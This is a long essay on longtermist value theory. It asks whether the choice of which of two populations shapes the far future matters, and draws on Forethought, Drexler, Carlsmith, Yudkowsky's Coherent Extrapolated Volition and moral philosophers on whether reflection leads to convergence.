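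On a linear view, twice the resources can produce twice the value, and there is no upper limit. Classical utilitarianism is the usual example. The part of the universe that humanity could affect contains about 20 billion galaxies, according to Forethought, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect the best uses of resources to be far better than almost all the others. If they are right, even a society that filled every galaxy could miss most of the possible value. They mention a survey in which over half of the respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as their second most intense, though this is weak evidence about what a civilization could do with a galaxy. Unless different uses of resources vary widely in value, small differences in values lose little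 even on a linear view. In the earlier case of the galaxies of joy and satisfaction, for example, both populations had linear values, and B still lost very little.

A linear view also implies that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Many people find this absurd and conclude that value must have an upper limit. But most views with an upper limit are also fussy.

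If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, which may contain vast numbers of alien civilizations, then humanity's contribution is tiny by comparison. Any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch, so the view is linear in practice over the range that humanity can affect.

If the limit applies only to the difference humanity makes, and is low enough for humanity to get close to it, the result depends on how good and bad things combine. Suppose an evaluator applies one limit to the total of good things and a separate, equal limit to the total of bad things, then subtracts the second result from the first. Forethought shows that this evaluator would be very hard to satisfy:

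1. Common-sense utopia around one star gets at least halfway to the limit on good things.
2. By the same measure, one star system's worth of bad things gets at least halfway to the limit on bad things.
3. A civilization that fills all 10²² stars within reach can get close to the full value for good things. But if one part in 10²² of what it creates is bad, it loses at least half of that value again.

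This evaluator would mainly care whether either A or B could prevent almost all cruelty. Probably neither could if each contained a few cruel people who had galaxies of their own.

The easygoing version subtracts the bad from the good before applying the limit. A small amount of cruelty then hardly matters, and a common-sense utopia can be mostly great. These values are satiable, meaning that a small share of the available resources can almost fully meet them. MacAskill and Moorhouse object that such a view can be absurdly sensitive to small changes. If the good and the bad exactly cancelled out across millions of galaxies, adding a single star with a common-sense utopia would turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly great one.

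OscarD, who also wrote the essay on a future dominated by the Chinese Communist Party, suggested a way around this in the discussion of the summary by MacAskill and finm. Value could be average welfare multiplied by a function of population that rises more slowly as the population grows. One extra star would then barely change the future's value. MacAskill agreed that this solves the problem, but replied that the view has others. For example, it would probably make near-term extinction look better than survival, because it would limit how good the future could be but not how bad. OscarD accepted these weaknesses and leans towards a linear view anyway.

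So every view here has some consequence that is hard to believe, including the linear ones, and the case against easygoing views depends on which consequences seem worst. Someone who can't decide between the views might average them. In an example from Forethought, an evaluator gives equal weight to each of three views. Common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on the one linear view and 0.8 on each of the two bounded views, so its average value is 0.53, which makes it mostly great. MacAskill and Moorhouse reject this method because it assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on all three views. When astronomers discovered in the 1920s that the universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought, someone using this method would have had to give the linear view less than a billionth of its former weight. The methods they find more plausible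 give linear views more influence, though MacAskill and Moorhouse don't draw strong conclusions from this.

### MacAskill's estimate

A very good future could be a narrow target that people hit because they aim at it. Few ways of arranging metal can fly, but aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. This possibility is why MacAskill has become more optimistic than a narrow target alone would suggest. In *What We Owe the Future*, he put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. Forethought reports that he raised this to nearly 10% after encountering some of the arguments in *Convergence and Compromise*, then lowered it slightly to 5–10% after further study.

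The higher figure reflects the chance that many people will work out what is best and pursue it, or that a minority will do so and trade with everyone else. It is still low because MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that people would agree closely enough, and because a few rulers could take control or groups could carry out destructive threats against each other. The estimate is a judgement and doesn't come from a model. The five-factor model happens to give a similar result, since 0.03 is about 5% of 0.64, but it assumes that nobody is trying to bring about any particular future.

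An average of 5–10% could mean that nearly all futures are mediocre, or that a few are superb and the rest almost worthless. If a few are superb, the choice between A and B matters mainly because it affects the chance of getting one of them.

### When both populations miss

A narrow target needn't make the choice between A and B important, because both may miss it by a similar margin. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a reason to expect this in Forethought's essay on convergence. They argue that the preferences humans share are far too imprecise to lead people to the same narrow target, and they compare such agreement to two people picking the same needle out of an astronomical haystack. If they are right, a member of A can't count on A to hit the target either.

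A and B may hardly differ on the factors where humanity does worst. Forethought argues that the suffering of the tens of billions of animals farmed every year may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over recent centuries. In the survey, A cares more about animals than B does, but if both kept farming them in the same way, both futures would have the same flaw. Most people in either population have never thought about many of the other questions, such as how many digital minds to create.

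Even so, a gap that looks small beside the total loss can be very important. Forethought considers a case in which humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century and, if it survives, can expect a future 10% as good as the best. Raising that 10% to 12.5% would be worth as much as eliminating the 20% risk of extinction. So if B's future would be 10% as good as the best and A's 12.5%, having A rather than B shape the future would be worth that much, even though both would fall far short of the best.

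## The view that shared human values decide most of the outcome

Someone who mainly wants their children to grow up healthy and loved has little reason to care whether distant galaxies go unused. By such people's standards, A and B might both produce excellent futures, and the half standard deviation between them might hardly matter. Three claims support this view: people everywhere want many of the same things, great wealth could satisfy most wants even where they differ, and most people care at least a little whether others get what they want.

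### What people already have in common

Almost everyone wants health, safety, affection, freedom from pain and good lives for their children. Suppose a member of B divides 100 points among the things they value, giving 90 to this list and 10 to matters on which A and B disagree. If value is a sum of these points rather than a product of factors, this person should still give a score of 90 to a future in which A delivers everything on the list but gets all the disputed matters wrong.

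Anthropologists' records offer some evidence that human societies share a core of moral values. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) tested the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to the problems of living and working together. They searched written accounts of 60 societies from around the world for seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting property. In 962 cases the text showed whether people thought the behaviour good or bad, and in 961 they thought it good. The exception was an account of the Chuuk, a Pacific island people, which says they admire open theft because it shows that the thief isn't afraid of anyone, although seven other passages show the Chuuk approving of respect for property.

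The researchers found approval of respect for property in 90% of the societies and of helping relatives in 78%, but approval of fair division in only 15%. The other societies may have had these rules too. The researchers tended to find more of the seven behaviors in societies with more written about them, and they defined fair division narrowly, leaving out general praise for sharing. But they also counted a bare mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval, which made a positive result more likely. Even so, they found no society that regarded any of the seven behaviors as bad overall.

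The study couldn't measure how strongly people held each value or what they did when two values conflicted. Curry and colleagues had the impression that some societies put family before the group while others put the group first, and that some demanded revenge where others preferred to keep the peace. A and B differ in this way too. Both care about animals and human convenience but weigh them differently.

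People can also share a rule and disagree about what it requires. In a comment published with the study, the psychologists Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as another to earn a sum of money. The player who worked more thought it fairer to divide the money in proportion to work, while the other thought equal shares were fairer. Another commentator, the psychologist Paul Bloom, points out that people everywhere also have moral views about sex and the treatment of the dead, which are hard to explain as rules for cooperation.

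Many of the seven rules also favour one's own side. The researchers' examples include siding with your family in a dispute and going to war to defend your group. Two populations can agree completely that loyalty is good and fight each other because of it. So the member of B can count on A's wish for healthy children only if A wants B's children to be healthy too.

Forethought's main reply to the argument from shared wants is that people agree about health, wealth and freedom largely because these are useful for almost any purpose. If two people with different ideals each listed improvements to the world in order of priority, both lists might start with curing easily treated diseases and ending extreme poverty, but they would eventually differ, perhaps only after the world had changed a great deal.

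People may also agree less than they appear to, because they can suffer for holding unusual moral views. Forethought gives the example of the Mormon Church, which endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president, under intense pressure from the US government, reported a revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. A population that no longer needed to trade with its neighbours or fear them would have less reason to conform.

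The reply is strong for wealth and weaker for affection or freedom from pain. Parents don't usually value their children's happiness as a means to something else, and they wouldn't stop valuing it once every child was happy. Two populations that both want their children to be happy will still agree about that when happiness is plentiful. But the 90 points in the example may describe only today's priorities. Someone might give only 10 points to creating as many happy lives as possible because they can do little about it at present. If they could create trillions of times more happy lives than exist now, that goal might outweigh everything else for them.

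A might also produce some of what B values without sharing B's reasons. Forethought notes that people with almost any goal will probably gather knowledge and build impressive things, which some evaluators value for their own sake. But they will usually produce less of these things than people whose goal is to produce them. For example, if Bob buys books because reading is useful and Alice wants to own as many books as possible, Alice will end up with far more books.

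### Satisfying different values at the same time

Populations don't need to want the same things if their values are satiable, so that each can get nearly all it wants from a small part of what is available. For example, let r be the share of all resources devoted to some value, and suppose that the degree to which it is satisfied is

S(r) = 1 − 10^(−200r)

The table compares this with a linear value.

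| Share of resources | Satiable value | Linear value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 37% | 0.1% |
| 0.5% | 90% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 99% | 1% |
| 2% | 99.99% | 2% |

If a hundred groups wanted completely different things and split resources equally, each would be 99% satisfied, provided their values were all satiable in this way. If their values were linear, the same split would leave each group only 1% satisfied, unless some of them could use the same resources.

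Many ordinary wants seem closer to satiable than insatiable. A person can live in only one house at a time and has a limited number of friends and hours in the day. People may want better medicine or longer lives than are possible now, but a civilization with billions of galaxies could presumably provide both to everyone alive today with a very small part of its wealth.

Eric Drexler, a researcher best known for work on nanotechnology, makes a version of this argument about conflict in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018). He looks for futures that "more or less everyone" would strongly prefer. He suggests that with enough productive power, the world could end poverty without anyone losing their relative position. For example, billionaires would build starships, and the poorest people would have only orbital spacecraft. He wants policies that the US military, the Chinese Communist Party,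 billionaires and the rural poor could all accept.

Drexler assumes that the value of wealth to its owner rises with its logarithm, so each doubling adds the same amount. Suppose two parties each start with half of all wealth. If total wealth grows by 50%, an equal split gives each party 41% of the gain in value it would get from taking 90% of the total, and a party left with 10% would be poorer than before. If total wealth grows a thousandfold, an equal split gives each party 92% of the gain in value from taking 90%, and even a party left with 10% would have 200 times what it started with. Trying to take 90% would also risk a war. In the thousandfold case, an 8% chance of gaining nothing would cancel the advantage of taking 90%, compared with a 59% chance in the 50% case.

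A logarithm never levels off, so these values aren't strictly satiable. Drexler concedes in a later article, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, that the logarithm doesn't capture how people feel about very large sums. Most people with $100,000 a year would care much more about doubling it than about receiving $200 million instead of $100 million, though the two differences are equal on a logarithmic scale. This suggests that extra wealth loses value to people faster than a logarithm implies, at least when they think about their own consumption.

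Drexler compares the future with the present, which is an easier standard to meet than the best feasible future. Everyone in A and B might prefer a shared future to today's world, even if some of them think it loses most of the value that was possible.

Some desires also conflict no matter how many resources there are. If A and B each want to be the more powerful of the two, a thousand times more wealth won't satisfy both. The article accepts that the desire for power over others remains a problem. More resources also won't resolve conflicts over some moral aims, even ones that would take few resources to achieve. A member of B who wants nobody anywhere to be cruel to animals won't be content with a galaxy of their own that is free of such cruelty.

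Forethought accepts that satiable values take few resources to meet, and recommends setting aside a small fraction of all resources for them. But it objects that as people grow richer, they satisfy the wants that level off quickly and spend more on those that don't, so they could end up using nearly all resources on unlimited wants. Suppose a ruler's satiable value S(r) accounts for 99% of what they care about, and a linear value accounts for the other 1%. They would do best to spend about 2.3% of their resources on the satiable value and 97.7% on the linear one.

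The same could happen across a population. If 99 people in 100 had all they wanted and no use for the remaining galaxies, the hundredth might take them. Unlimited wants could also be selfish. Forethought imagines people who collect galaxies, build ever more shrines to themselves, make thousands of blissful copies of themselves or compete to have the largest work of art. There is also little sign so far that very rich people run out of things to want for themselves. As weak evidence, Forethought estimates that billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would bring in $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income.

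An evaluator can lose little value even if most of the universe is used for things the evaluator considers worthless. Suppose the ruler who was 99% satiable kept the 2.3% of galaxies and lost the rest to somebody who filled them with worthless sculptures. The ruler would lose only about 1% of the attainable value. The outcome would be a disaster only for an evaluator who needed those other galaxies or who thought the sculptures were actively bad.

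But A may be able to satisfy B with 1% of its resources and still choose not to. A is more likely to satisfy B if its people care about others.

### Caring whether others get what they want

Human values include tolerance and a willingness to help people whose values differ from one's own, as Carlsmith has emphasised. The formula for a satiable value shows how even a little concern of this kind could protect B. Suppose A controls everything and has a linear value of its own, but also cares to some extent about how satisfied B is. Let w be the value A places on satisfying B completely, compared with using all the resources for A's own purposes. If A gives B a share r, A's total value is

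(1 − r) + w × S(r)

A will choose the r that makes this as large as possible.

| A's concern for B (w) | Share A gives a satiable B | How satisfied B is | Share A gives a linear B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 0.33% | 78% | 0% |
| 10% | 0.83% | 98% | 0% |

When w is 10%, A gives up less than 1% of its resources and B gets nearly everything it wants. If B's values are linear in resources, B gets nothing in any of these cases, because A values each galaxy more for its own ends than for B's. That would change only if A cared more about B than about itself, or also believed in something like fair shares.

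Concern also has no effect below a threshold, which is about 0.2% in this example. Carlsmith describes a person who sincerely wishes every ant well but has so many other priorities that the wish never affects what they do. For A's concern to help B, A must also understand what B wants and provide that, rather than what A thinks would be good for B. A missionary who cares deeply about B's people might spend generously on them and still leave them with a future they would hate.

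Many people clearly pass the threshold with family and friends. It is less certain that they pass it with strangers, because the rules in the study of 60 societies mostly concern relatives, allies and superiors. Curry and colleagues found plenty of praise for generosity, but often couldn't tell whether the generosity was meant for relatives, friends or everyone.

The economist Benjamin Enke, in *Market exposure and human morality*, studied the folklore of 943 pre-industrial groups. Groups with more trade and money told tales that put more weight on trust and on universalist moral values, which apply to strangers as well as to one's own group. Enke offers tentative evidence that markets caused part of the difference. If so, concern for strangers depends partly on how people live, and it might weaken in a society so rich that nobody needed to deal with strangers. It might equally survive out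 of habit or principle.

People may also fail to care about beings that can't speak for themselves. Forethought points out that groups who suffered discrimination often won better treatment by protesting, striking and persuading others. Chickens can't do this, and people kill about 200 million of them a day. Digital minds are a harder case because their makers could design them never to complain and even to enjoy serving. A society that cared only about giving everyone what they wanted would see nothing wrong with this, since these minds would have what they wanted. An evaluator who thought such servitude bad in itself could consider it a catastrophe.

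A's concern for animals might therefore matter more to some evaluators than its concern for B. If both populations were well above the threshold, the gap between them in the survey would have little effect on the animals. If A were just above it and B just below, only A would protect them.

### Which evaluators have reason to be reassured

The argument is strongest for evaluators whose values centre on particular people and can be satisfied with limited resources. A grandmother in B who wants her descendants to be safe, free and close to each other could be almost completely happy with a future that A shaped, even if A did things she found pointless in a billion other galaxies. She would need A to care a little about her family, or at least to leave them a small share of resources and not threaten them, but A would not have to agree with her about religion, art or the best kind of happiness.

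Whether concern for people is satiable depends on which people count. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider mass-produced digital minds that could together gain so much from resources that their claims would be stronger than any human's. According to a *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'*, we should probably create such minds if adding happy people to the world is good. If it isn't, whether we should create them depends partly on whether doing so benefits people who already exist. Someone who cares only about existing people and their families can run out of people to help, but someone who thinks every additional happy life makes the world better never will, even if each life is easy to satisfy.

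The case fails for people who value scale without limit, such as that second evaluator. They include classical utilitarians and anyone who wants as much beauty, knowledge or worship as the universe can hold. If A gave such a person 1% of all galaxies and used the rest in ways that person thought worthless, they would lose 99% of the attainable value. Greater abundance wouldn't reduce that percentage, because it would raise the value of the best feasible future as fast as the value of their share. They would have to hope that A's own goals happened to produce much of what they valued.

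Most members of A and B probably have values of both kinds, and few have ever had to choose between them. One test is whether they would trade a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a 90% chance of the best feasible future and a 10% chance of extinction. Someone who would refuse has mostly satiable values, at least for now. But Forethought thinks that people who reflected with the help of superintelligent advisers might well become much more likely to adopt linear values. If the grandmother did, she might see the future that once delighted her as a very small part of what A could have achieved.

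## Whether reflection would bring two populations to the same values

Suppose that in a survey of social values, Emma, an American, ranks personal liberty first and Wei, in China, ranks social harmony first. They disagree about a law that would let officials delete online posts likely to provoke violence. Would they still disagree if they knew every relevant fact, made no mistakes in reasoning and could think for as long as they liked? If such reflection would bring their two populations to the same values, it would matter much less which population shaped the long-run future, provided that population reflected before it acted.

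### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, tried to describe such reflection precisely enough for a superintelligent AI to predict its results and act on them. His first example is a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he wrongly thinks the diamond is in it. Fred has decided on box A, but the diamond is in box B, so Yudkowsky says that Fred's "volition" is box B. To extrapolate someone's volition is to work out what they would want after certain improvements:

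- **They know more.** Fred learns which box holds the diamond.
- **They think faster.** This includes thinking better, as when another week's thought would reveal a simpler plan.
- **They are more the people they wish they were.** Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but he also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it. Yudkowsky wouldn't count the murder as part of Fred's volition.
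- **They have grown up further together.** The AI has to predict how people would influence each other, because nobody matures alone in a padded cell.

Yudkowsky uses three terms for what can go wrong when predicting what a person would want after reflection. "Spread" is unpredictability. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse a banana if offered one and complain if not. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now, who might accept it at once or find it incomprehensible.

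The wishes of different people "cohere" when many of them strongly agree, with little spread or muddle, and few strongly disagree. This isn't a majority vote, since a clear, strong preference held by 10% of humanity could outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to need more agreement before making something happen than before preventing it. Suppose our distant future selves will probably treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. That may not be a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but it probably is a reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes we have. (Before publishing, he demoted these rules to optional extras, because they might make a flawed procedure too hard to replace.)

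Yudkowsky doesn't assume that Emma and Wei would converge. Where people's extrapolated wishes diverge, he thinks the AI should leave options open, and he accepts that humanity may turn out not to want anything coherent. He also accepts that the result could be ugly, for example if 80% of people formed a selfish bloc and voted to exclude the other 20%. He refused to rule this out with a built-in bill of rights, because the programmers would then be imposing their own values on everyone. As a safeguard, he suggests a "Last Judge", a person who looks at the predicted outcome and can only approve it or switch the AI off.

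He does give some reasons to expect agreement. He argues that many disputes rest on different guesses about facts or on poor solutions to problems, and that on reflection people would disown some of the impulses behind the rest. He adds that hatreds tend to cancel out. Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other, for example, want opposite things, whereas the wishes of people who loved everyone, like Gandhi and Martin Luther King, add up. That would give kindness more influence over a joint decision, but it doesn't show that reflection would make more people kind.

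Two sides could also accept the procedure without agreeing about anything else. Yudkowsky imagines unusually cautious al-Qaeda programmers who adopt it because they expect that anyone who knew more would embrace Islam. Emma and Wei might both accept it for a similar reason, each expecting the other to come around to their values.

### A shared human mind

Yudkowsky also argues, in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008), that human minds have nearly the same design. Complex adaptations need many genes that work only in combination. If a mental ability needed six genes, and 10% of people carried each one independently of the others, only one person in a million would have all six, so natural selection would hardly favour the genes. A gene that depends on another can spread only once the other is common, so by the time an adaptation has dozens of parts, practically everyone has it. Individuals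 can still vary in small ways, as birds with wings of the same design may differ in how smooth their feathers are. He allows an exception for differences between the sexes. *On Universality and Uniqueness*, a paper in evolutionary psychology, similarly tries to reconcile a universal human nature with the genetic uniqueness of every individual.

If this is right, Emma and Wei have the same basic emotions and the same basic ability to follow an argument, so their reflection would at least start from similar minds. But Yudkowsky told a reader that the rule doesn't cover ideas, because people can change many parts of an idea at once. The weights that Emma and Wei give to liberty and harmony presumably depend a good deal on their upbringing, and the genetic argument applies little to those.

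Other readers questioned the biology. Natural selection can keep several versions of a gene in circulation if each does best while it is rare, and this could preserve differences in personality. One reader made the more basic objection that what all humans share can't settle disputes between them, because no human could hold a moral view that was contrary to human nature.

### Ideal advisers and fully rational agents

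Philosophers had been using idealized selves for some time before Yudkowsky. Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, used them to explain what is good for a person, as distinct from what is morally right. Suppose Wei had unlimited powers of thought and imagination and complete knowledge of himself and his surroundings, and call this version of him Wei+. On Railton's account, what is good for Wei is what Wei+ would want Wei to want, if Wei+ were back in Wei's position. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) discusses why Railton defines a person's good in this indirect way. What Wei+ wants for himself would be a poor guide because his situation is so different. For example, Wei might benefit from an encyclopedia, but Wei+ already knows everything in it.

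This account doesn't require Emma+ and Wei+ to agree, since they advise different people. Emma+ might recommend a life of argument and Wei+ a quiet one. To reach shared moral views, Emma and Wei would also have to agree on how to weigh one person's good against another's. Someone who puts their own family first could know every fact and still refuse to weigh everyone's good equally.

The philosopher Michael Smith made the much stronger claim in his 1994 book *The Moral Problem* that all fully rational agents would converge in what they want. Such an agent has no false beliefs, knows everything relevant, imagines the options vividly and has coherent desires. Smith meant every possible agent, not just every human. If all humans happened to want only pleasure, he reasoned, their agreement would be an accident, and creatures who wanted something else would have a different morality.

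Smith could still allow people to prefer different flavours of ice cream. Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, explains how, using Allan Gibbard's distinction between tastes and ideals. Gibbard dislikes spinach but is willing to eat it if he ever comes to like it, so his dislike is a taste. His opposition to cruelty is an ideal, because he wants not to be cruel even if he came to want to be. People with opposite tastes can agree that everyone should have what they like. But for full convergence, they would have to agree about which preferences are tastes and which are ideals, and share all the same ideals. Sobel points out that this includes personal ideals that have nothing to do with morality, such as wanting to dress fashionably even when one doesn't care how one looks.

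Smith's evidence is that moral argument tends to produce agreement and has ended disputes that once looked as entrenched as today's. Sobel replies that much of this agreement had causes other than good reasoning. The winning arguments often contained mistakes, the people with most reason to object were in no position to, and the two sides already shared a culture and a moral vocabulary. Some speakers persuaded people for reasons unrelated to their arguments' quality, and many relied on religious authority. Smith would need examples of very different cultures that came to agree because of the facts and good reasoning.

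Forethought offers other explanations for the spread of liberal values in recent centuries. The spread may have been an accident of history that a German victory in the Second World War or an industrial revolution in China could have prevented. Liberal values may suit industrial economies, or countries may conform to each other because this makes trade easier and war less likely. None of these explanations gives us reason to expect the trend to continue in a world where human labour no longer has economic value.

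In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) agrees that the defence of convergence in his book thirty years earlier failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who study each other's arguments and adjust their own principles and judgments until these fit together. Shinger ends up a utilitarian and Shcanlon a contractualist, who thinks that right actions follow principles nobody could reasonably reject. One of them may have started from bad premises, but Smith can't say which without already knowing the moral truths that convergence was supposed to establish.

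Smith now tries to derive moral requirements from what it is to be an agent, meaning a being that forms beliefs and acts to satisfy its desires. He expects the result to be a deontological theory, in which duties limit how people may treat each other. Emma and Wei could accept the same duties and still want to do quite different things with an empty galaxy.

Smith tried to show that reflection would lead even aliens to the same values as humans. Americans and Chinese could converge even if aliens never did, so the failure of his argument doesn't show that these two populations won't.

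### What the facts could settle between Emma and Wei

Much of the argument over deleting posts is about facts. Emma believes that deletions rarely prevent violence and that officials will use them to hide their own failures. Wei believes that rumours often start riots and that officials would mostly delete the dangerous ones. Emma might expect the law to silence 1,000 harmless critics for every life it saves, while Wei expects 10. They could find the real figure through good research.

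They might still disagree about how many harmless critics it is acceptable to silence to save a life. Suppose Emma would accept up to 50 and Wei up to 200. Both will support the law if the real figure is 20, and both will oppose it if the figure is 500. If the figure is 100, only Wei will support the law, even though they agree about what it does.

Some of the difference between 50 and 200 may also come from factual disagreement. Emma may set a low limit because she thinks that critics save lives by exposing dangerous factories and corrupt police. Wei may set a high one because he thinks that public quarrels destroy trust for a generation. If they learned the truth, their limits would change and might become equal. Removing inconsistencies could have the same effect. Emma might notice that she would happily silence people who harass her sister, and Wei might remember how angry he was when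 an official deleted his complaint about a polluted river.

New technology could reveal whether any difference remains. Imagine a society whose founders designed its children to grow up with no wish to disagree with anyone. Officials never need to silence a critic, everybody is happy, and no quarrel turns violent. If Wei wanted harmony because conflict causes suffering, he should think this society no better than a free one that is equally safe and happy. If he values harmony for its own sake, he may think it close to perfect. Emma may think it a catastrophe, although nobody there has any complaint, and she and Wei could still disagree even if they both knew everything about the place.

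Gibbard's distinction between tastes and ideals affects how much they would lose from such a disagreement. If liberty is a taste of Emma's, she can be content for Wei's people to live as they like in their own galaxy. If it is an ideal, she will want them to be free even if they don't want to be, however far away they live. A survey in which people only rank liberty and harmony can't show whether liberty is a taste or an ideal for them.

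### Which idealized self to trust

The philosopher Sharon Street argues that what people would value on reflection depends on the values they start with. She discusses an "ideally coherent Caligula", whose highest aim is to torture other people and who has no values that conflict with it (*In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, 2009). A person who reflects tests some of their values against others. Caligula has nothing to test this aim against, so he could learn every fact, remove every inconsistency and still want to torture people. He makes no mistake by his own standards, and on Street's view no other standards determine what he has reason to do.

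A real person could hardly be so single-minded, and neither Emma nor Wei is anything like Caligula. Emma wants her neighbours to get along, and Wei doesn't want officials running his life, so each can see some merit in the other's view. Street's argument shows that rationality alone can't guarantee that they will converge, but it leaves open whether people whose values start as close as theirs would come to share the same ones.

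It also isn't clear that Emma has just one idealized self. Sobel and the philosopher Connie Rosati both doubt that full information would give a person one authoritative verdict even about their own good. To compare two lives fairly, an idealized Emma would have to know what each is like from the inside. But life in a traditional religious community may feel as it does partly because its members have never known anything else. An idealized Emma who remembers living in New York can't experience that life as they do, yet she needs the memory to make the comparison. Rosati adds that people with different characters respond differently to the same information, and that absorbing so much would change Emma's character. The ordinary Emma might have no particular reason to trust the person who resulted.

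Carlsmith pursues this worry in *On the limits of idealized values*, an essay about the view that what you should value is whatever an idealized version of you would value. He imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe wants to create intricate patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors. He can't explain why, except to say that they are a bit like happiness and a bit like abstract jazz. The ordinary Carlsmith would rather create a world of happy puppies, and galaxy Joe warns that this would be a ridiculous mistake. On the view Carlsmith is examining, there is no independent truth about value that could settle whether galaxy Joe has discovered something precious or gone badly wrong.

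More ordinary choices raise the same problem. Suppose a novel that contains no falsehoods regularly turns altruistic readers into egoists. A version of you that has read it will say it gave you insight, while a version that hasn't will call it brainwashing. The order in which you read books or meet people might also matter, even if you eventually read and meet them all.

Carlsmith finds no satisfactory way to choose the right procedure for reflection. Having full information doesn't settle conflicts between a simple principle and a strong intuition. You could use the procedure you now prefer, but you may be torn between several, and you might prefer the wrong one. Leaving the choice to your idealized self is circular, because you need a procedure to define that self.

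Two populations could get stuck at this point. Emma might trust the conclusions she reaches alone, free from social pressure. Wei might trust those he reaches with his family and teachers, in a discussion that seeks everyone's agreement. Each would think the other's method likely to lead people astray, so their dispute about liberty and harmony would recur as a dispute about how to reflect. Yudkowsky's requirement that people grow up "farther together" isn't obviously neutral between these methods.

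Carlsmith thinks that where nearly all of a person's plausible idealized selves agree, their agreement deserves some weight. Hardly any of them, for example, would want to torture cats or eat as many bricks as possible. The various procedures might converge, though Carlsmith regards this as a hope. Carlsmith also thinks people partly create their values by choosing what to become. If so, there may not yet be a fact about what Emma or Wei would value on reflection, or about how large the gap between their populations would be.

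### Reflection as a random walk

In Forethought's essay on convergence, MacAskill and Moorhouse compare reflection to a walk through a space of possible views, with each step at least partly random. People today have only just set out. Technology could make the walk much longer by letting people alter their own minds and bodies almost beyond recognition, or rely on superintelligent advisers with different training and personalities.

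Learning can also give people aims they would never have thought of, rather than corrected versions of their old ones. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to hunt well and become chief with a computer scientist who wants to know whether a huge, randomly filled board in the simple simulation Conway's Game of Life could end up blank.

A toy model shows what would happen to populations A and B if reflection were a random walk. On one moral question, the standard deviation of individual answers within each population today is defined as 1, and the two populations' averages are 0.5 apart. Everyone then takes 10,000 steps of reflection, each of which moves their answer by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1. Random steps partly cancel, so the total movement after n steps has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √n, which is 10 after 10,000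 steps.

| How people reflect | Spread within each population | Gap between the averages | Standardized difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reflection yet | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Each person wanders alone | 10 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Each population wanders as a group | 1 | about 11, on average | about 11 |
| Each person wanders alone, but every step also closes 1% of the distance to one shared view | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |

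If each person's values drift independently, people end up disagreeing with each other about ten times as much as before, and the original gap between A and B becomes negligible by comparison. A member of A would then have just as much to fear from a randomly chosen compatriot as from a randomly chosen member of B. If the members of each population share teachers, media and advisers, their values drift together, so they stay as close to each other as they are today while the two populations move far apart. A random walk therefore produces a large gap between populations only if people reflect in national groups.

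In the last row, a very weak pull towards a shared view outweighs all the randomness. Evidence provides such a pull on factual questions. Nobody knows whether anything provides one on the question of how much liberty is worth, or whether it would pull both populations towards the same answer. In experiments on moral reasoning, researchers can observe only the first few steps of reflection.

In the model, A and B can also converge with each other while their members don't. Suppose reflection turned half of each population into followers of Shinger and half into followers of Shcanlon. The averages would be identical, so the standardized difference would be zero, but both populations would be deeply divided. It would then matter little whether A or B took control, though it could matter a great deal which half of either population did. If reflection instead united everyone in A around one doctrine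 and everyone in B around another, the choice between A and B would matter more than it did before reflection, despite complete agreement within each population.

### Moral truth and free parameters

In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill says he was surprised by how many people expect values to converge enough that even a single ruler of the whole world would have quite a good chance of creating a near-best future. Some of these people don't believe in objective moral truth. MacAskill and Moorhouse think such convergence is unlikely whether or not objective moral truth exists.

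If moral realism is false, people who reflect can only work from their own attitudes, in ways they themselves endorse. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that this leaves too many "free parameters", questions that neither facts nor logic can settle. Even if Emma and Wei both became classical utilitarians, they could disagree about which kind of pleasure is best, as Carlsmith suggested, and about which brains or machines produce it most efficiently. If they valued things besides pleasure, they would also need to agree on how much each is worth relative to the others. Further free parameters concern reflection itself, such as how much weight to give to simplicity and how far to depart from one's original views because of an argument.

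Small chances of disagreement add up quickly. If reflection left 50 independent questions of this sort, and Emma and Wei had a 99% chance of agreeing on each, they would have about a 61% chance of agreeing on them all. With a 90% chance on each, that would fall to about 0.5%. But an exact match is necessary only if every disagreement would greatly reduce the future's value. In the 90% case they would still agree on about 45 of the 50 questions, which might be enough if value isn't fragile.

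MacAskill and Moorhouse think people are more likely to converge on the same moral beliefs if moral realism is true, because there would then be a truth to converge on. They doubt that people would act on those beliefs, given how strange they expect the truth to be. Some philosophers, called internalists, hold that you can't sincerely believe an act is wrong without being at least somewhat motivated to avoid it. If they are right, people who like their present way of life might avoid learning the truth, as some now avoid lectures about how much they should give to charity. Externalists think you can sincerely believe an act is wrong and have no motivation to avoid it. If they are right, everyone in A and B might accept the same moral theory and live as before.

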